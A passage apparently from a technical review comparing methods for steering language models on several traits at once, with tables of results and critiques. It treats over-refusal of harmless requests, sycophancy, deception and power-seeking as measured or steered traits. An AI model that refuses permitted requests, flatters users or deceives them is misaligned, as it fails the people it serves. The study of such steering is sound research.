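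The model still refused 98.3% of plainly harmful requests, down from 99.4%. These requests didn't use jailbreaks, though, and Goyal and Daumé found that steering against over-refusal makes models more vulnerable to them.

The neutrality score needs more caution, because it depends on a search for apologetic phrases. Many successful replies opened by apologising for being unable to give a one-word answer. That apology is only about the format, so a reply could go on to pick a side and still pass. The combined score of 53.75% also doesn't match a whole number of answers out of 120, but it does match 43 out of 80. Since 80 of the questions are about ideology, the combined run may have left out the 40 questions about culture and lifestyle.

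The method also worked on two Qwen2 models. Steering for all three tasks at once raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 0% to 58% on neutrality, from 76% to 97% on false premises and from 88% to 99.5% on harmless requests. All three scores were higher than when the researchers steered for one task at a time. The 72-billion-parameter version rose from 0% to 81% on neutrality and was already close to the maximum on the other two tests. MMLU accuracy fell by about half a point in both models.

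### Whether separate heads explain the result

Xiao and colleagues attribute their success to the small overlap between the heads that matter for each task. Of the top 50 heads for each task, the false-premise task shared two (4%) with the other tasks, while the preference and harmless-request tasks shared seven (14%).

Two sets of 50 heads drawn at random from 1,600 would share 1.6 on average, so two shared heads is about what we would expect from unrelated tasks, while seven is more than four times the chance average. The two tasks that share seven heads both depend on whether the model refuses, which would make sense of the larger overlap. They also lost more from being combined (8.75 and 7.5 points) than the false-premise task did (3.35 points), which is consistent with the explanation. However, three tasks are very few, and an appendix to the same paper seems to list false premises and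 harmless requests among the tasks that overlap by more than 10%.

The researchers also applied the edit to other sets of heads, steering for one task at a time.

| Heads edited | False premises corrected (%) | Neutral on preferences (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.56 | 10.83 | 67 |
| Random | 84.68 | 10 | 69 |
| Most accurate for classification | 82.29 | 12.5 | 67.5 |
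| Chosen by path patching | 85.17 | 62.5 | 96 |

On the two tasks that involve refusal, the choice of attention heads made a very large difference. As in other cases, heads that classified the examples well were nearly useless for steering.

On false premises, random heads scored 84.68% and the chosen heads 85.17%, a difference of one answer out of 209. The paper's statement that random heads have almost no effect is therefore wrong for one of its three tasks. The relevant information may be spread over many heads, or disturbing almost any head may make the model less likely to accept the false premise. Either way, the gain doesn't depend on finding a few special heads. Small differences mean little here, since the paper's main results give 89.47% for the same task and method, nine answers more than the 85.17% in this comparison.

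Using separate heads doesn't fully separate the edits either, because every head adds its output to the same residual stream. A more direct test would apply the same Gaussian edit with all three tasks sharing one set of heads. If the combined scores collapsed, that would suggest the method depends on separate heads; otherwise, adapting the edit to the prompt would be the likelier explanation for its results.

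### Giving each trait its own coordinate

Overlapping directions are a problem even when the edits adapt to the prompt. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, from October 2026, handles them with a change of coordinates. Let the columns of U be the trait directions, each of length 1. The method computes

z = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀh and r = h − Uz

Here z lists the coefficient of each direction in the part of h that lies in their span, and r is the rest of h. The method changes z to z′ and rebuilds the hidden state as h′ = r + Uz′.

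Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and h = (2, 1). Then the coordinates are z = (1.25, 1.25), because 1.25 units of each direction add up to (2, 1). Raising the first coordinate to 2.25 changes the hidden state to (3, 1) and leaves the second coordinate at 1.25. But the second trait's reading, the dot product of its direction with the hidden state, rises from 2 to 2.6. The method therefore decouples two traits only if the model's later layers respond to something like the coordinates rather than the readings.

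The example also shows that adding 1 to a coordinate is the same as adding the trait's direction to the hidden state. The new coordinates therefore make a difference only if the method sets them to a target instead of adding to them. The paper's main version sets them, using a scale where −1 is the average negative example and +1 is the average positive one. When two directions overlap, setting ordinary readings one after another causes the second change to partly undo the first, and using the coordinates avoids this.

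The paper's main example is a psychotherapy assistant, which should be warm without flattering the patient. The scores are percentages, and a higher score means more of the trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, orthogonalised addition | 51.5 | 42.0 |
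| Both, orthogonalised targets | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the model's warmth. Orthogonalising recovered about a third of the loss, but the model was still much less warm than at the start. Addition in the new coordinates should be identical to plain addition, so the gain from 30 to 42 in the fifth row presumably comes from some other difference, such as the size of the steps.

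The paper blames the remaining loss partly on its training examples, hardly any of which were warm without being sycophantic.

A broader test used five pairs of traits with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87, such as power-seeking and coordinating with other AI systems. The researchers held one trait's strength fixed, varied the other's, and measured how much the fixed trait's score moved. The average standard deviation of that score was 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with orthogonalised targets. Setting the readings in sequence without orthogonalising them gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last, an average of 0.67. Orthogonalising therefore removes the dependence on order but doesn't reduce the average disturbance.

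The same pattern appeared when the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B away from bias and toxicity and toward truthfulness all at once. The table shows how often the model preferred the better of two answers.

| Method | Bias (%) | Toxicity (%) | Truthfulness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 59.5 | 89.0 | 63.0 |
| Plain addition | 48.0 | 47.0 | 43.5 |
| Addition within each vector's useful range | 59.0 | 81.0 | 54.0 |
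| Readings set to targets | 72.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| Orthogonalised targets | 69.5 | 95.0 | 78.5 |

Plain addition made all three scores worse, much as Xiao and colleagues had found with their own requirements. Limiting each vector to the strengths at which its trait rises steadily prevented most of the damage. For these three requirements, setting the readings to targets then produced large gains, and orthogonalising the directions slightly reduced them. The questions only test which of two given answers the model prefers, so the results may not carry over to text it writes itself.

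### Rotating once toward all the traits

Ghasemi and colleagues (June 2026) rotate the hidden state instead of adding vectors to it, so a trait with a long vector can't dominate the others. Their method, ORBIT, starts with two directions for each trait k. One is the difference of means, scaled to length 1 and written bₖ. The other is the main direction in which the pairs' differences vary, made perpendicular to bₖ. The edit then works as follows:

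1. **Build a joint subspace.** Find perpendicular axes that span the directions of all the traits. Split each hidden state into the part inside this subspace, h_in, and the part outside it, which stays unchanged.
2. **Gate each trait.** Compute gₖ = max(0, −h · bₖ), which is zero if the trait's reading is already positive.
3. **Choose a target.** Add up the directions gₖbₖ and scale the sum to length 1 to get t. If every gate is zero, leave the token alone.
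4. **Rotate.** Replace h_in with ‖h_in‖t.

ORBIT does this at two points in every layer, but only for the token the model is currently processing. An optional step then adds a small push toward the traits that need it, and the researchers tune the size of the push for each combination.

Suppose two traits have perpendicular directions, and ignore the extra direction for each. If the readings are −3 and −4, the gates are 3 and 4, and the rotation changes the readings to 3 and 4. If the readings are −3 and 4, only the first gate is open, so the rotation turns the whole vector toward the first trait. The readings become 5 and 0, so the second trait loses its entire reading even though it needed no correction. The gates therefore fully protect a token only if it already shows every trait.

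The main tests used the five conversational tones and five personality traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. The table shows the average scores out of 10 that a language model gave for the personality traits.

| Model | Traits at once | No steering | Sum of vectors | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 | 3.99 |
| | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 3.75 |
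| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 1.29 | 2.89 | 3.48 |
| | 2 | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
| | 3 | 1.79 | 1.84 | 3.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.91 |
| | 2 | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |
| | 3 | 1.86 | 2.21 | 3.83 |

ORBIT beat the sum of vectors every time, and coherence stayed between 88 and 90 out of 100, compared with 93 or 94 without steering. But the traits remained weak, with no score much above 4 out of 10. As the researchers added traits, the average gain shrank in two models and grew in the third. The share of targeted traits that improved fell from at least 96% with one trait to between 58% and 72% with three. Those figures come from the paper's table. For some of the same comparisons, the figures in its text are lower, such as 57% instead of 81% for two traits in the smallest model.

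The gains on tones shrank more, from 2.3–2.9 points with one tone to 0.4–0.6 with three. With three tones, the plain sum of vectors scored slightly higher than ORBIT in two of the three models. In Llama 3.1 8B, ORBIT scored 5.16 with four tones and 4.90 with five. The unsteered model had already scored 5.16 with three tones, so ORBIT may not have helped with four or five.

Nearly all these tests strengthened traits, including deception. ORBIT can also suppress a trait, and in a small test it made replies more casual and less expert. A test of reducing deception while improving safety and fairness would be more relevant to an operator.

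### Adding each vector at its own layer

Simply adding two steering vectors can sometimes satisfy two aims if each is added at a different layer. In experiments from September 2026, Kang and colleagues controlled both output language and conciseness this way. They added the language vector about a fifth of the way through each model and the conciseness vector a little before the middle. They scaled both vectors to length 1, so that only the chosen strengths determined how far each vector shifted the hidden states.

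One test steered replies to 70 harmless English prompts to be both shorter and in another language, using several target languages. The score combined how often the reply was in the right language, how much shorter it was than the unsteered reply, and how relevant it was. All four models generally scored lower with steering than when a prompt simply asked for a short answer in the target language. The results varied a lot between languages.

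The researchers suspect that this variation comes from the overlap between the two vectors at late layers. But the overlap was small and neither vector was applied at a late layer, so it is a weak explanation for the poor results. The overlap was also greater for languages that need more tokens, so it may just reflect the length of the text.

Language and conciseness are easy to steer at separate layers, because steering for language worked best at an early layer. If steering for honesty, safety and fairness works best at the same few middle layers, giving each vector its own layer would mean moving some of them to layers where they work less well.

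### Editing the features of a sparse autoencoder

Another way to separate traits is to edit the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a hidden state, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder's encoder and decoder are

z = ω(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

where ω turns negative numbers into zeros and ĥ is an approximate reconstruction of h. Each entry of z is one feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable concept.

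*Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses contrast pairs to select two sets of features for each requirement. The good features are active on some of the good examples and none of the bad ones, and the bad features are the reverse. While the model writes, the method increases each good feature by k times its average value on the good examples, sets the bad features to zero, and decodes the result back into a hidden state.

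The selection rule is strict, since a single activation on the wrong side disqualifies a feature. Decoding also loses whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so the hidden state changes somewhat even if the method edits no features.

The researchers tested Gemma 2 2B on refusal of harmful requests, stereotypes in continuations about groups of people, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA, using 200 prompts for each. The table compares sparse steering with difference-of-means vectors on each requirement alone and on all three together.

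| Method | Harmful requests refused (%) | Fairness score | Truthfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 94.0 | 0.825 | 0.867 |
| Difference of means, separately | 99.0 | 0.958 | 0.947 |
| Difference of means, summed | 96.0 | 0.897 | 0.907 |
| Sparse steering, separately | 100.0 | 0.965 | 0.973 |
| Sparse steering, together | 98.0 | 0.944 | 0.933 |

When the researchers combined the requirements, sparse steering kept 62% to 85% of the gains it had made on each requirement separately, while the summed vectors kept 40% to 54%. Sparse steering produced 1.12 grammatical errors per hundred tokens, compared with 1.40 for the summed vectors and 0.87 without steering.

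The summed vectors improved all three requirements here, although combined vectors had failed badly for Xiao and colleagues. One likely reason is that these requirements conflict less. No test penalised the model for refusing harmless requests, so a general push toward caution could only raise the safety score. In the fairness test, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 6% with both combined methods, which may reflect such a push.

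The gain in the truthfulness score also overstates how much more truthful the model became, because the score averages truth and informativeness. When sparse steering targeted all three requirements together, truth rose only from 0.926 to 0.935, while informativeness rose from 0.808 to 0.931.

The method also needs an autoencoder trained for the right layer of the model. He et al. chose Gemma partly because a public set already existed. Encoding and decoding add computation for every token. The researchers also warn that good contrast pairs may be hard to write for less clearly defined traits.

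### Training the edit

Since the combined vectors need to suit one another and adapt to the text, a researcher can also learn them jointly. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, do this with a method called MAT-Steer. Its edit has the form

h′ = h + Σ gₖ(h)vₖ

where the vectors vₖ and the gates gₖ are both learned. Each gate decides how strongly to apply its vector to a given token. Training makes the edited hidden states of undesirable answers resemble those of desirable ones. It also favours edits that leave most tokens alone, and vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

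Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to bias, toxicity and truthfulness together. According to *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, which reprints their results, scores rose from 51.8% to 60.3% on bias, from 48.1% to 57.6% on toxicity and from 49.9% to 61.9% on truthfulness. That paper's researchers couldn't reproduce the original data split, and their unsteered score on toxicity was 89%, so the results don't show which method is better.

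MAT-Steer barely changed the scores when Ghasemi and colleagues trained it on the personality traits they studied. On two traits at once, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.42 without steering, 1.51 with MAT-Steer and 3.08 with ORBIT. ORBIT's developers ran this comparison, on a task MAT-Steer wasn't designed for.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, drop fixed vectors altogether. Their method, K-Steering, trains a small neural network to recognise which of several traits a hidden state shows. The network gives a score for each trait, and the edit is

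h′ = h − α∇L(h)

where L is the average score of the traits to avoid minus the average score of the wanted traits. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the hidden state toward the wanted traits. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same for every hidden state, and the method would reduce to adding an average of probe directions. A nonlinear classifier gives different directions for different hidden states, so it can adapt to the prompt.

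Oozeer and colleagues steered three models toward up to three tones or debate styles at a time. K-Steering, which edits hidden states along a classifier's gradient, scored higher than averaged difference-of-means vectors in every setting. But the scores came from a second classifier with the same design, applied to the model's final layer. Following one classifier's gradient might raise a similar classifier's score without changing the text much.

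To check this, the researchers took the combinations on which the two methods differed most and asked a language model to judge the text. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases. Random guessing would agree at least that often about 15% of the time, so the check is weak support even for the most favourable cases. In tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, K-Steering had almost no effect on two or three personality traits, but they used a smaller classifier and trained it for fewer rounds.

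Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged, but they lose much of steering's convenience because they need labelled examples for every trait and a training run that the operator has to repeat whenever the set of traits changes. K-Steering also computes a gradient through its classifier for every token. An operator with enough labelled data to train MAT-Steer could fine-tune the model instead, and should compare the two.

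The table lists what each method requires, which cause of failure it addresses, and how close its tests came to covering honesty, safety and fairness together. None of the joint tests distinguishes a model's beliefs from its output, so they measure truthfulness or error correction rather than honesty.

| Method | What it needs | Cause of failure it addresses | Tested on honesty, safety and fairness together? |
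| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse activation control | Path patching for each task; hundreds of contrast examples | Requirements that share components; prompts that need opposite changes | Nearly: false premises, over-refusal and political or lifestyle preferences |
| Orthogonalised steering | One vector per trait; a search for its useful range | Overlapping directions; dependence on order | Nearly: truthfulness, toxicity and bias, on two-option questions |
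| ORBIT | Contrast pairs; tuning if the boost is used | Unequal vector lengths; overlap; tokens that need different changes | No: tones and personality traits |
| Separate layers | One vector per trait; a search over layers and strengths | Poorly chosen layers and strengths | No: language and conciseness |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | A trained autoencoder; contrast pairs | Several concepts mixed in one direction | Nearly: truthfulness, harmful requests and stereotypes, but not over-refusal |
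| MAT-Steer | Labelled examples; training for each set of traits | Overlap; tokens that need different changes | Nearly: truthfulness, toxicity and bias |
| K-Steering | Labelled examples; a trained classifier; a gradient for every token | Hidden states that need different directions | No: tones and debate styles |
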